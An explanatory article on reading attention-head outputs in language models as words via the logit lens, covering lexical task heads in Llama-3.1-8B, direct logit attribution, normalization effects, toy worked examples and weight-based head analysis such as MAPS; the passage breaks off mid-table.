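# Reading attention heads as words: do matching logit-lens decodings show a shared representation of a task?

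## The question, and the parts of a model it concerns

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network by studying the computation inside it as well as its inputs and outputs. One of their methods, which takes little compute, translates the vectors inside a language model into words. For some parts of some models, these words seem to describe the task the model is doing, but it isn't obvious how much we can conclude from that.

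Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, has 1,024 attention heads, small units that carry information from one position in a text to another. They are arranged in 32 layers of 32, with both layers and heads numbered from zero. When the model is given the prompt "The capital city of Japan is" and the output of head 25 in layer 16 is translated into words, the top five entries are "cities", "Cities", the Chinese word for "city", "towns", and "cities" again without a space in front. The prompt "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:" contains neither "city" nor "capital", but it produces the same top five in a slightly different order. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report this case in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* and find that the words change with the task. The same head gives "companies" and "firms" on a prompt about which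 company produces the Mini E, an electric car, and "countries" and "nations" on a prompt about the country of a national park.

Yang and colleagues conclude, roughly, that the model forms an internal encoding of the task, and that this encoding is the same whether the user states the task or only illustrates it. They call this a shared task representation. A task representation encodes what to do (name the capital), as distinct from the result of doing it (Tokyo). They use the term "lexical task heads" for heads whose output translates into words for the task.

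If they are right, anyone monitoring a model's internals could use one list of heads to identify the task, even in prompts that never name it. A list compiled from plain instructions would still work when a user conveyed the task through examples. The conclusion would also bear on the familiar problem that a model's accuracy varies with the prompt. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for the antonyms of one set of words, its accuracy differed by as much as a factor of four depending on how they put the request. If all those prompts activate the same encoding, something else must cause the difference, such as how strongly each prompt activates it.

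Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) give reason for caution, though. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, they asked the same question about a different kind of task representation and found that instructions and examples engage mostly different heads. They concluded that it may be difficult to monitor for a task across every form of presentation. A monitor built on instructions could miss a task presented through examples.

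### From tokens to scores

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can take as input or produce as output, about 128,000 for Llama 3.1. The word "cities" with a space in front and the same word without one are separate tokens, so both appear in the list above. Given a prompt, the model computes a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

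What lies between the prompt and the scores is mostly addition. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which in this model is a list of 4,096 numbers. The vector starts out as an embedding of the token at that position. Each layer then contributes to it twice, first through its attention heads and then through a feed-forward network, a block that works on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of these models on the fact that the heads of a layer work independently and that each one simply adds its result to the stream. So the vector at the last position, after the last layer, is a sum:

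$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{l}\Big(\sum_{j} a_{l,j} + m_l\Big)$$

Here $x_0$ is the embedding, $a_{l,j}$ is the output of head $j$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ is the output of that layer's feed-forward network. The term for the head in the example is $a_{16,25}$.

To get scores from this vector, the model normalizes it (roughly, rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. That matrix holds one direction $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary, and the token's score is the dot product of the two:

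$$\text{logit}(t) = u_t \cdot \text{norm}(x_{\text{final}})$$

The further the vector points along the direction for "Tokyo", the higher "Tokyo" scores. Many treatments leave out the normalization to make the sum easier to see, including the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Anyone decoding an actual head has to include the normalization.

Because the final vector is a sum, a researcher can take one term, such as $a_{16,25}$, and apply the normalization and the unembedding matrix to that term alone. This is the logit lens, and it produced the lists of cities and companies above. The model itself applies the unembedding matrix only to the whole sum, after fifteen more layers have followed layer 16. Those layers can respond to what the head added, or remove it. According to Elhage and colleagues, information stays in the stream until a later layer deletes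 it, and they saw hints that certain heads and neurons do this by adding the negative of what is already there.

The same paper also reports that the embeddings and the unembedding directions mostly occupy a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions. Layers can use the rest to pass information to one another, and that information need not show up when a head is read as a list of tokens.

### What an attention head does

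A head has two jobs, and they separate cleanly. It has to settle which positions to take information from, and it has to settle what to add to the stream once it has taken it. With $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$ as it enters the layer, the head's output at position $i$ is

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

The numbers $A_{ij}$ are attention weights, which are positive and add up to one. The query-key circuit computes them by comparing a query vector from position $i$ with a key vector from each position $j$ up to and including $i$, which determines where the head reads from. The output-value circuit, $W_{OV}$, is a fixed matrix that transforms what the head reads into the vector it writes to the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, this circuit reduces its input to 128 numbers before mapping it back to the stream's 4,096 dimensions, so each head can write only to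 a subspace of at most 128 dimensions.

The prompt "The capital city of Japan is" contains the word "city". If a head's query-key circuit picks out that word and its output-value circuit passes it on roughly unchanged, the head would decode to "city" or "cities" by copying, without encoding a task. This is plausible, since Elhage and colleagues judged that 10 of the 12 heads in one of their small one-layer models did a significant amount of copying.

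The prompt with London and Seoul offers no such word to copy, so "cities" has to come from the examples or from something that earlier layers computed from them. The same five tokens may therefore have been produced in two different ways. Yang and colleagues also expect task detection to differ between the two kinds of prompt, since one states the task and the other leaves it to be inferred. But literal copying cannot fully explain the decodings even for instructions. On "The antonym of push is", head 22 of layer 13 decodes to "opposite" and "reverse", neither of which is in the prompt.

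### Two ways of asking, and three ways of intervening

An instruction-based prompt states the task in words, while an example-based prompt shows it through pairs of inputs and outputs and leaves the last output blank. The instructions that Yang and colleagues used for capitals range from a full sentence about what the user wants to just "Country -> Capital", and their example-based prompts vary in how many pairs they contain and which ones. A claim about "however the task is posed" therefore has to hold across different prompts within each style as well as between the two styles.

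Decoding alone cannot show that a head affects the model's output. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) warn in their survey, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, that explanations drawn from vocabulary readings are correlational, not causal. To learn about causes, researchers change something inside the model and see whether the output changes.

Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run of a model with one saved from another. Rai and colleagues illustrate this by saving a component's output on "The capital city of France is", inserting it while the model processes "The capital city of Italy is", and checking whether the answer moves from Rome toward Paris. This swap tests for information about the country. To transfer the task rather than one country's answer, Yang and colleagues first average the saved outputs over many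 prompts.

In ablation, the researcher removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with an average, and measures how much worse the model performs. Patching can show that a component is enough to restore some of a behaviour, while ablation can show that the behaviour depends on it, and a component may pass only one of these tests.

A function vector is a vector computed from a model's activations on a task. Adding it to the model's activations on another prompt makes the model perform that task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) build one by choosing a small set of heads with strong causal effects, averaging each head's output over many prompts that give examples of the task, and summing the averages. Davidson and colleagues extended this kind of task representation to instructions.

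### What the words can be

When a head does decode to a sensible word, the kind of word matters a great deal, as in the earlier example of the capital of Japan.

The head may decode to the answer, "Tokyo", to other members of the answer's domain, such as "Paris" and "London", or to the domain's label, "city", as head 25 of layer 16 does. Yang and colleagues call heads that decode to the answer retrieval heads, though other authors use that term for heads that fetch an answer from a long context. The function vector that Todd and colleagues extracted for capitals decodes to members of the domain, and its top five tokens are Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. For the Mini E, the answer would be "BMW", other domain members would include "Honda" and "Fiat", and the domain label would be "company".

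Members and labels would affect the model's output differently, though they are easy to confuse because a reader who sees "Paris, London, Madrid" readily thinks of "capitals". When the prompt asks for the capital of Japan, a vector that raises the scores of all capitals helps narrow the options even if no later layer responds to it, although something else must then pick out Tokyo. Raising the score of "cities" directly favors a wrong answer, so the label can help only if some later part of the model responds to it. Yang and colleagues propose that the retrieval heads respond to the label, and that it steers them toward the one fact about Japan that the prompt calls for.

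Some decodings don't fit these categories. On a similar prompt with examples of capitals, head 31 of layer 29 decodes to "travel", "tour" and "tourist", which relate to cities but are neither names of cities nor words for them. On the antonym prompt, "opposite" names the relation between input and output rather than a domain, since any word with an opposite can be an antonym. This arguably makes it better evidence for an encoding of the task than "city" is.

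### Four claims

The step from "this head decodes to 'cities'" to "the model has a shared representation of the task" passes through at least four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. On a given prompt, the head's output lies near the directions of certain words.
2. It does so reliably, across many prompts for the same task.
3. Later parts of the model use that content in producing the answer.
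4. The content represents the task itself, and it is the same content however the user poses the task.

The two lists of cities are direct evidence only of nearness to certain words on two prompts. Testing reliability requires deciding beforehand which words count and how often they must appear, then counting them.

Decoding a head's output into words can't establish that later layers use what was decoded. The words could be a by-product that no later layer uses. If patching the head's output restores the right answer, then the output matters. But the output is a vector of 4,096 numbers, and a patch moves all of it at once, so the part that matters might not be the part that decodes to "cities".

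The phrase "shared task representation" suggests the last claim, which requires two things that a matching pair of lists does not establish. First, the content should specify the task and not merely the kind of answer. The label "city" fits both Canberra, the capital of Australia, and Sydney, its largest city, so it doesn't show which of the two was requested. Similarly, head 25 of layer 16 gives "countries" both when the input is a national park and when it is some other landmark. Second, the representation should be the same in both cases. Two vectors can agree on their top five tokens out of 128,000 and still differ in many other ways, some of which later layers may depend on.

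To get from the word "cities" to the strongest claim, a researcher has to test these claims in turn. The first step is to decode the head carefully and determine whether its tokens name a domain at all. The second is to check how regularly those tokens appear under both styles of prompt. The researcher then has to intervene on the decoded content and look for any task information the words leave out.

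## Decoding what a head writes on a given prompt

Head 25 of layer 16 adds a vector of 4,096 numbers to the residual stream, and a few matrix multiplications decode that vector into the word "cities". Researchers can do some of these steps in more than one way, and their choice can change how strong a word looks or even which word comes first.

### From the prompt to a ranked list

The researcher runs the model on the prompt and saves its activations at the last position, where the model is about to answer. As Elhage and colleagues set out, the output-value circuit $W_{OV}$ consists of two matrices. The value matrix $W_V$ turns the stream at each position into a short value vector, and the output matrix $W_O$ brings the weighted sum of these vectors, $z_i$, back to full width:

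$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, \hat{x}_j \qquad\qquad a_i = W_O\, z_i$$

The hat on $\hat{x}_j$ means that the layer normalizes the stream before the head reads it, which is standard in modern models according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024).

Llama-3.1-8B joins the vectors from a layer's 32 heads, each 128 numbers long, end to end and multiplies the result by one large output matrix. To isolate a single head, the researcher uses only that head's slice of the matrix. For head 25, the slice is columns 3,200 to 3,327, counting from zero.

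Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, tested whether a head's short vector $z_i$ can be decoded without the output matrix $W_O$. Using GPT-2 medium and 100 factual prompts such as "The capital of Norway is", they padded each head's short vector with zeros to full width, decoded it, and compared its top 50 tokens with those of the attention block's output and of the model's final output. They found no relation. When they first multiplied the vector by the head's slice of $W_O$, the lists did overlap, and the overlap grew in deeper layers apart from a drop near the end. They interpret the numbers in $z_i$ as coefficients that set how much of each column of $W_O$ the head adds to the residual stream, rather than as coordinates in that stream.

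With $a_i$ in hand, the researcher applies the model's final normalization, takes the dot product with each token's row $u_t$ of the unembedding matrix, and sorts the tokens by score:

$$\text{score}(t) = u_t \cdot \text{norm}(a_i)$$

### Where in the prompt the words come from

Because a head's output is a sum over source positions, a researcher can also decode the positions one at a time:

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} c_{ij}, \qquad c_{ij} = A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, \hat{x}_j$$

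This helps us check whether the head is copying. If almost all of the score for "cities" on "The capital city of Japan is" came from the position of the word "city", copying would be the natural explanation. Attention weights alone don't show how much each position contributes, since a large weight on a short value vector adds little to the residual stream, but they are a reasonable guide to which positions to examine. In GPT-2 medium, Katz and Belinkov found that the value vectors with the highest weights also shared more top tokens with the head as a whole.

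By the time layer 16 reads the stream at "London", though, sixteen earlier layers have added to it, and their heads may have brought in information from other words. *Logit prisms* separates these contributions by further splitting the stream at the source position into the token's embedding and the output of each earlier layer. In its example, a head in layer 15 reads from the position of "France", and the embedding of "France" itself contributes more to the output score through that head than any earlier layer does.

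### What the logit lens was first used for

The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who applied it to the whole residual stream rather than to single heads. The post mostly concerns a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers and a stream of 1,600 numbers. Nostalgebraist multiplied the stream after each layer by the matrix that the model uses at the end. On a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the early layers gave nonsense or rough guesses, and later layers gave better ones, often close to the final prediction well before the last layer. After "model with 175", for instance, the lens gave "million" at an intermediate layer, although the model's final prediction was a comma.

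The whole stream is a running total, so we can ask what the model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. Even then, the predictions don't always improve steadily. The documentation page *transformer_lens.ActivationCache*, from the interpretability library TransformerLens, tracks the rank of "road" through a tiny model given the prompt "Why did the chicken cross the". The rank improves to 78, worsens to 387 one layer later, and ends at 6.

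A head's output is one addition to the residual stream. nostalgebraist described the lens as showing what the model "believes" after each step, not how it updates that belief within the step. Decoding a head applies the lens to the update, and there is no particular reason for an update to look like a guess at the next word. Katz and Belinkov give an example from GPT-2. On "The capital of Japan is the city of", the two largest heads in one attention block decode to "Yamato", an old name for Japan, and "cities". Neither is the answer, but the lens applied to the whole stream gives "Tokyo" a probability of under 1% before that block and 25% after it.

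### A model small enough to work by hand

Consider a model whose stream has three numbers and whose vocabulary has five tokens. One of its heads writes the vector (1, 0.1, 0). Leaving normalization aside for the moment, each token's score is the dot product of its unembedding row with that vector:

| Token | Unembedding row | Score |
|---|---|---|
| city | (2, 0, 0) | 2.00 |
| cities | (1.8, 0.3, 0) | 1.83 |
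| Tokyo | (1, 2, 0) | 1.20 |
| the | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.55 |
| company | (0, 0, 2) | 0.00 |

By the standards of the real examples, this would count as a head that writes the domain label. Its top two tokens are "city" and then "cities", although the head output is closer in direction to the row for "cities" (about 3.7 degrees away) than to the row for "city" (about 5.7 degrees). The token "city" ranks first only because its row is longer. A dot product increases with row length, so a token with a very long row will rank near the top for many different vectors.

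The same problem can affect a whole language. Course notes from the Bau Lab at Northeastern University discuss the well-known observation that a model's middle layers decode to English while it translates French into Chinese. The model may be using English as an intermediate language, or, the notes suggest, the unembedding matrix may favor English tokens. One way to check for this bias is to decode random vectors of the same size and see which tokens come up anyway.

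If the sign is reversed, so that the head writes (−1, −0.1, 0), the scores become −2.00 for "city", −1.83 for "cities", −1.20 for "Tokyo", −0.55 for "the" and 0 for "company". The top token is now "company", although the head does nothing to promote it and only pushes the city words down. Katz and Belinkov decoded such a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. On a prompt where the model should answer "Mary", the head gave "Mary" the lowest rank in the vocabulary. The top ten tokens don't show what such a head does, so the bottom of the list is worth printing as well.

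### How much the head writes

Suppose the head writes a vector a tenth as large, (0.1, 0.01, 0). All the scores shrink by the same factor, to 0.2 for "city" and 0.183 for "cities", for example, so their order stays the same. If we turned these scores into probabilities, "city" would get 22%, barely more than the 20% it would get if all five tokens had equal scores. With the full-sized output, "city" would get 38%.

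Normalization erases this difference. Llama models use a version called RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, the gain $\gamma$:

$$\text{norm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\text{rms}(x)}, \qquad \text{rms}(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2}$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and $d$ is the width of the stream. We set every gain to 1 for now. The root mean square of (1, 0.1, 0) is 0.58, and that of the smaller vector is 0.058. Dividing each vector by its own root mean square gives (1.72, 0.17, 0) in both cases, so "city" gets the same score, 3.45, and the same probability, 47%. A head's output therefore decodes to the same probabilities as an output ten times larger in the same direction.

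Direct logit contribution avoids this by dividing the head output by the root mean square of the full final stream, which is the number the model itself divides by:

$$\text{contribution}(t) = u_t \cdot \left(\gamma \odot \frac{a_i}{\text{rms}(x_{\text{final}})}\right)$$

TransformerLens calls this direct logit attribution, and its documentation gives the reason for the choice of divisor: the scale is a property of the entire stream at that position, so one has to reuse the saved value instead of normalizing each component afresh. Suppose the final stream in the toy model is (1, 5, 1), whose root mean square is 3. Then the two methods compare as follows, with the same final stream for both sizes of head output:

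| Token | Either output, normalized alone | Direct contribution, full-sized output | Direct contribution, output a tenth as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| city | 3.45 | 0.67 | 0.067 |
| cities | 3.15 | 0.61 | 0.061 |
| Tokyo | 2.07 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| the | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| company | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

The ranking is the same in every column. With RMSNorm it has to be, because the two methods' scores differ only by a positive factor. For a Llama model, then, the choice of method doesn't change which tokens make the top ten, but it does change the size of their scores, and so how much the ranking appears to matter. Yang and colleagues pick out lexical task heads with a test that looks only at the top ten tokens and ignores size. They measure the length of the head outputs separately and find it greater on average when the model answers correctly. Katz and Belinkov found that in GPT-2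 medium, only the few largest heads in a block shared top tokens with the block's combined output.

A high score also does not show that a reading makes sense. *Task vectors & analogy making in LLMs* describes Llama 2 reversing short sequences of numbers. At the last position, the output of the attention block in layer 15 decodes to "revers" with a score of 0.75 and "reverse" with 0.68, although neither word is in the prompt. But the fragments "mat" and "shal" score nearly as high, at 0.67 and 0.66, and at an earlier position in the same layer the fragment "ipt" has the highest score, 0.95.

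Direct contributions add up, so we can compare a head with the rest of the model. The toy model's final scores are 3.67 for "Tokyo" and 0.67 for "city", so it answers "Tokyo". The head supplies all of the 0.67 for "city" but only 0.40 of the 3.67 for "Tokyo". Researchers often measure a head's contribution to the difference between the right answer's score and a wrong answer's score. Here that contribution is 0.40 − 0.67 = −0.27, so the head slightly favors the wrong word on the direct path.

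The sum is exact only because the scale stays fixed. If we deleted the head from the toy model, the final stream would be (0, 4.9, 1), its root mean square would drop from 3 to 2.89, and every remaining score would grow a little. The score for "Tokyo" would then fall by 0.27 instead of 0.40, and the score for "company" would rise slightly, though the head contributed nothing to it. In a real model with a thousand heads, one head usually changes the scale much less than this. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* fine-tunes GPT-2 models until they work without normalization layers, so that direct logit attribution gives a component's exact direct effect. This reduces accuracy only slightly (for the largest model, the prediction loss rises by about 0.03).

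### Gains, biases and extra normalization

So far the learned gain has been 1, but other values can distort the decoding more than the scale can. Suppose the toy model's final gain is (0.5, 3, 1). The head output (1, 0.1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.3, 0) before multiplication by the unembedding matrix, and the scores are now 1.10 for "Tokyo", 1.00 for "city" and 0.99 for "cities". The vector that decoded to the domain label now decodes to the answer, so the head's classification, in Yang and colleagues' terms, changes from lexical task head to retrieval head.

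The reading with the gain is the right one for finding how the head affects the model's scores, because the head's output passes through the gain before reaching them. Not every published reading includes the gain. The plots in nostalgebraist's original post show the stream after normalization but before the learned step, whereas Katz and Belinkov apply the whole final normalization.

They also have some evidence that learned normalization treats words unequally. They decoded the stream in GPT-2 medium before and after the normalization at the start of an attention block. Function words such as "the" and "not" lost the most probability, and content words such as "Microsoft" gained the most. This is a reason not to assume that the final normalization's gain is harmless, but they tested a different normalization, so the result doesn't show how much the final gain matters in any given model.

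GPT-2 brings a further complication. It uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the vector's mean $\mu$, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, and adds a learned bias $\beta$ as well as applying the gain:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

If a researcher applies this whole formula to one head, the bias changes each token's score by an amount that doesn't depend on what the head wrote. Words that the bias favors will then appear in the lists of unrelated heads. Because the bias doesn't come from any particular head, a fair account of a single head's contribution leaves it out. The same goes for the bias that some models add after the attention output matrix.

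Other models normalize in more places. Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, adds together the outputs of all the heads in a layer, normalizes the sum, and only then adds it to the stream. What head $h$ really contributes to the stream is therefore not $a_h$ but

$$\tilde{a}_h = g \odot \frac{a_h}{\text{rms}\big(\sum_{k} a_k\big)}$$

where $g$ is the gain of this extra normalization and the sum runs over all the heads in the layer. The gain can reorder the tokens, just as the final gain can, and the divisor means that a head's contribution shrinks when its neighbors write more. Three of the 13 models that Yang and colleagues studied belong to the Gemma 2 family. A decoding of their heads has to include this step before it gets to the final normalization, or else it describes a vector that never enters the stream.

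### Words that a head writes on every prompt

Some heads decode to similar words whatever the task. In Yang and colleagues' examples for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, head 17 of layer 31 decodes to "wrong" and "same", among other words, both on a prompt with examples of antonyms and on a prompt about the next item in a sequence. Someone who saw only the antonym prompt might well take these words for a rough description of the task.

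A simple remedy is to average the head's output over many prompts and decode only the difference from that average. If the toy head writes (0.9, 0, 0) on average, the difference on this prompt is (0.1, 0.1, 0), and the scores are 0.30 for "Tokyo", 0.21 for "cities" and 0.20 for "city". Most of the original "city" score came from the head's average output, and the part specific to this prompt scores highest for "Tokyo", the answer.

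Subtracting a head's average output over many different tasks removes what the head always writes and leaves what is specific to the task. If the average covered only prompts about capitals, subtracting it would also remove the task-specific part under study. Head 25 of layer 16 gives words for cities, companies or countries depending on the task, so a constant output of "cities" can't explain its list. The subtraction is well worth doing for a head that a researcher has seen on only one task.

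### What the reading assumes

A direct contribution is simple arithmetic. Unless a later layer cancels the head's output, it remains in the stream at the end and raises the score of "cities" by the stated amount. Saying that "cities" describes what the head wrote at layer 16 is a stronger claim.

The logit lens assumes, among other things, that the stream uses the same coordinates at layer 16 as at the output, which need not be true. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 while rotating its internal vectors at every layer. All the information would survive, but the lens would give nonsense. Suppose a later layer in the toy model swapped the first two coordinates of the head's output, so that (1, 0.1, 0) became (0.1, 1, 0). The lens would still give "city" at the earlier layer, but the vector that reached the output would favor "Tokyo" with a score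 of 2.1.

There are two reasons to expect real models to behave better than this. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so keeping the coordinates the same is the easiest thing for the model to learn. Training also usually penalizes large weights, which favors many small changes over a few drastic ones. Neither reason proves that the coordinates stay roughly the same. Some other lenses correct for drift in the coordinates by first mapping the vector to the final layer. *J-Lens* confirmed on GPT-2 that one of these, the Jacobian lens, gives exactly the same result as the logit lens if the map leaves the vector unchanged.

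The reading also assumes that the direct path from the head to the output is the one that matters. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, leaves out the normalization and writes a head's effect on the scores as the sum of two parts:

$$W_U\,a + W_U\,R(a)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and $R(a)$ is everything the rest of the model computes in response to the head. The logit lens gives only the first term, but the proposal that retrieval heads respond to the label "cities" is about the second.

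## Decoding a head from its weights alone

To decode a head on a prompt, a researcher has to choose the prompt, and a head may do other things on prompts that nobody tried. The alternative is to skip the prompt. A head's output-value circuit is a fixed matrix, and so are the embedding and unembedding matrices on either side of it. Multiplying them together gives a score for every pair of tokens. If $e_s$ is the embedding of an input token $s$, the score for an output token $t$ is

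$$M(s,t) = u_t \cdot W_O W_V\, e_s$$

The entry for "Japan" and "Tokyo" is the amount the head would add to the score of "Tokyo" if it put all its attention on the bare embedding of "Japan", ignoring normalization and biases. The row for "Japan" ranks every output token by this amount.

Elhage and colleagues introduced this matrix for models with one or two layers of attention and no feed-forward networks. In a one-layer model the heads have only embeddings to read, so the matrix describes exactly what they write. The matrix has 2.5 billion entries per head for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and more than 16 billion for Llama 3.1's vocabulary, so the practical problem is deciding which entries to look at.

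Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, applied the idea to full pretrained models, mainly GPT-2 medium. They reasoned that if the residual stream is readable as vocabulary at every layer, we can translate a head's input into token scores and back, and treat the head as a map from words to words. Translating back strictly requires an inverse of the embedding matrix, but they used its transpose because people read only the top of a list, and with the usual inverse the top few tokens represented the full vector poorly. For a few of the model's 384 heads, they printed the 50 highest-scoring pairs and found heads for gender, geography, word parts and spelling, among others. But they picked these heads by hand, so we can't infer from the examples how many heads are readable.

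### A small case: opposites

Restricting the matrix to 54 pairs of single-token opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", leaves 108 rows and 108 columns. For head 1 of layer 9 in Pythia-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters, the word's opposite has the highest score in a little over 60% of rows. Some of the misses result from how the list pairs words. For example, the head maps "loud" to "soft", which counts as an error because the list pairs "soft" with "hard".

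Another head in the same model responds to "north" with "north", "south", "east" and "west". It writes members of the word's category, including opposites, so it could be mistaken for a weak antonym head from its score alone. In two small models out of 13, the best-scoring heads were of this kind. The other 11 models seem to have antonym heads. In two of the four models with the strongest antonym heads, replacing the top-scoring head's output with its average hurt antonym prediction more than doing the same to any other single head. A high score in the matrix is therefore a decent but not dependable guide to which heads matter for a task.

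To compute these scores, the words are first passed through the model's first layer, which helps turn each token into something later heads can use. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) took a similar step in *Successor Heads*, a study of heads that map "Monday" to "Tuesday" and "1" to "2". They put the first feed-forward network between the embedding and the head, and called the result the effective OV circuit. So a "bare" token in this kind of work has usually been processed a little before it reaches the head.

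### MAPS: scoring every head for a known relation

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, turned the method into a survey of whole models, which they call MAPS. They begin with a relation, such as country to capital, and a list $D$ of token pairs that express it. A head's score is the share of pairs in which the right output is among the top $k$ tokens of the input's row:

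$$\phi(M) = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (s,t) \text{ in } D \text{ with } t \text{ in the top } k \text{ of row } s}{\text{number of pairs in } D}$$

For most relations they set $k$ to 10, or to 25 for Llama 3.1, whose larger vocabulary has more tokens for the same word. They count a head as implementing the relation if it scores at least 15%. The list of capitals for Llama 3.1 has 45 pairs, so a head qualifies if it gets at least seven countries right.

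This threshold is low, but random matrices rarely meet it. Elhelo and Geva generated random heads whose weights had the same average and spread as those of the real heads. In five of their six models, no random head passed for any relation. In GPT-2 xl, five passed for at least one relation, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads.

They tested 20 relations of four kinds (algorithmic, factual, linguistic and translation) in GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, two sizes of Pythia and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The number of heads for a given relation varies a lot between models. GPT-2 xl has 60 heads for country to capital, and the best one gets 98% of the pairs. Llama-3.1-8B has five, and its best head gets 49%.

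To test whether these scores predict what heads do when the model runs, they gave the model short prompts such as "This is a document about England", decoded each head's output at the last position, and computed the same score from it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between the two scores across heads was 0.85 for mapping a country to its capital. For mapping a word to its last letter, it was 0.67 when they forced each head to attend only to the word and 0.36 when they let it attend freely.

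They also removed heads and measured the damage. For each relation they set to zero the outputs of the highest-scoring heads at the last position, and compared this with removing the same number of random heads. Some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After removal | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 19 | 89% | 22% | 91% |
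| Country to language | 30 | 98% | 49% | 99% |
| Copying | 150 | 100% | 6% | 100% |
| Object to category | 34 | 74% | 66% | 75% |
| Noun to pronoun | 35 | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| English to Spanish | 54 | 94% | 97% | 93% |

The result for capitals is strong, especially since accuracy on five other tasks stayed at 87% with the same 19 heads removed. But only five heads pass the 15% threshold. The experiment removed heads with any score above zero, so it supports the ranking more than the cutoff. For pronouns and Spanish, the model did just as well without the heads the method picked out.

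Most of these relations map a question to its answer. A head that maps "Japan" to "Tokyo" is a retrieval head in Yang and colleagues' terms, not a lexical task head. Likewise, the antonym head in Pythia-1b writes "cold" for "hot", whereas head 22 of layer 13 in Llama writes "opposite". The MAPS relation closest to domain labels is object-to-category, with pairs like "tiger" and "animal", but it gives the category of the input rather than of the answer, and no head in Llama-3.1-8B passes the threshold for it. Finding a head that writes "city" when the task is to name a capital would require pairs such as "Japan" and "city", which are easy to write but are not among the 20 relations.

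### Describing a head without a relation in mind

A list of relations can only find what somebody thought to put on it. Elhelo and Geva therefore also worked in the other direction, from a head to a description. Taking the largest entries of the matrix, as Dar and colleagues did, has two drawbacks: tokens with long embeddings crowd the top, and many of the entries may come from a single row. Elhelo and Geva instead rank input tokens by how much the head stretches them:

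$$\sigma_s = \frac{\lVert W_O W_V\, e_s \rVert}{\lVert e_s \rVert}$$

They keep the 30 tokens with the highest ratio, list the top five outputs for each, and ask OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to describe any pattern. One head in Pythia 6.9B maps "week" to "month", "month" to "year" and "years" to "decade". Another maps "psori" to "skin", "retinal" to "eye" and "hippocampal" to "brain", which is fairly close to writing a domain label.

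GPT-4o reported a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. Five graduate students then checked a random sample of 272 heads, counting a pattern as real if it held for at least 20 of the 30 tokens. For 80% of these heads, GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern. When a pattern existed, it found one 95% of the time, and the students rated fewer than 2% of its descriptions poor. Most of its errors (87%, or about 17% of all heads in the sample) were patterns that the students couldn't see. If the sample is typical, more than a quarter of the heads with a description have no visible pattern, so the 62% figure overstates how many heads have one.

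Newer language models can examine the weights directly. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small character-level models, without their embedding and unembedding matrices. In all 15 runs, its answer included the head that Kundu's measurements had shown to be copying. Asked what language the models had learned from, it answered "English" all 15 times, although one had learned from Python code and another from Japanese in Latin letters. This limit may not be fundamental, since GPT-6 Astra named the language correctly in all six attempts in the study that Kundu was replicating. Still, unlike copying, a head for capitals can't be recognized without knowing what tokens mean.

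Another shortcut ignores the input tokens. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) projects each token's unembedding direction onto the subspace that a head's weights span, then lists the tokens whose directions keep the most length after projection. For the output matrix, the list shows which words the head is well suited to writing, but not when it would write them.

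### Why the two readings can disagree

The matrix describes what a head would write if it attended to a bare token, but on a real prompt the head may attend to something else. For example, Elhelo and Geva find that head 11 of layer 8 in GPT-2 small scores 0.88 for copying names. When the prompt is "This is a document about" followed by a name, the head puts that name among its top tokens only 23% of the time. When the prompt shows two names being repeated and then gives a third, it does so 92% of the time. The output-value circuit is the same in both cases, and Elhelo and Geva attribute the difference to how much attention the name receives.

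Even when the head does attend to the expected word, what it reads there is no longer an embedding. Suppose the toy model from the previous section has a second head. Its output-value circuit turns the first coordinate of its input into (0, 1, 0), the second into (1, 0.1, 0) and the third into (0, 0, 1). Let the embedding of "Japan" be (1, 0, 0), and let earlier layers add a different signal at that position depending on the task. Without normalization, the scores are:

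| Input at "Japan" | Head output | city | cities | Tokyo | the | company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), bare token | (0, 1, 0) | 0.00 | 0.30 | **2.00** | 0.50 | 0.00 |
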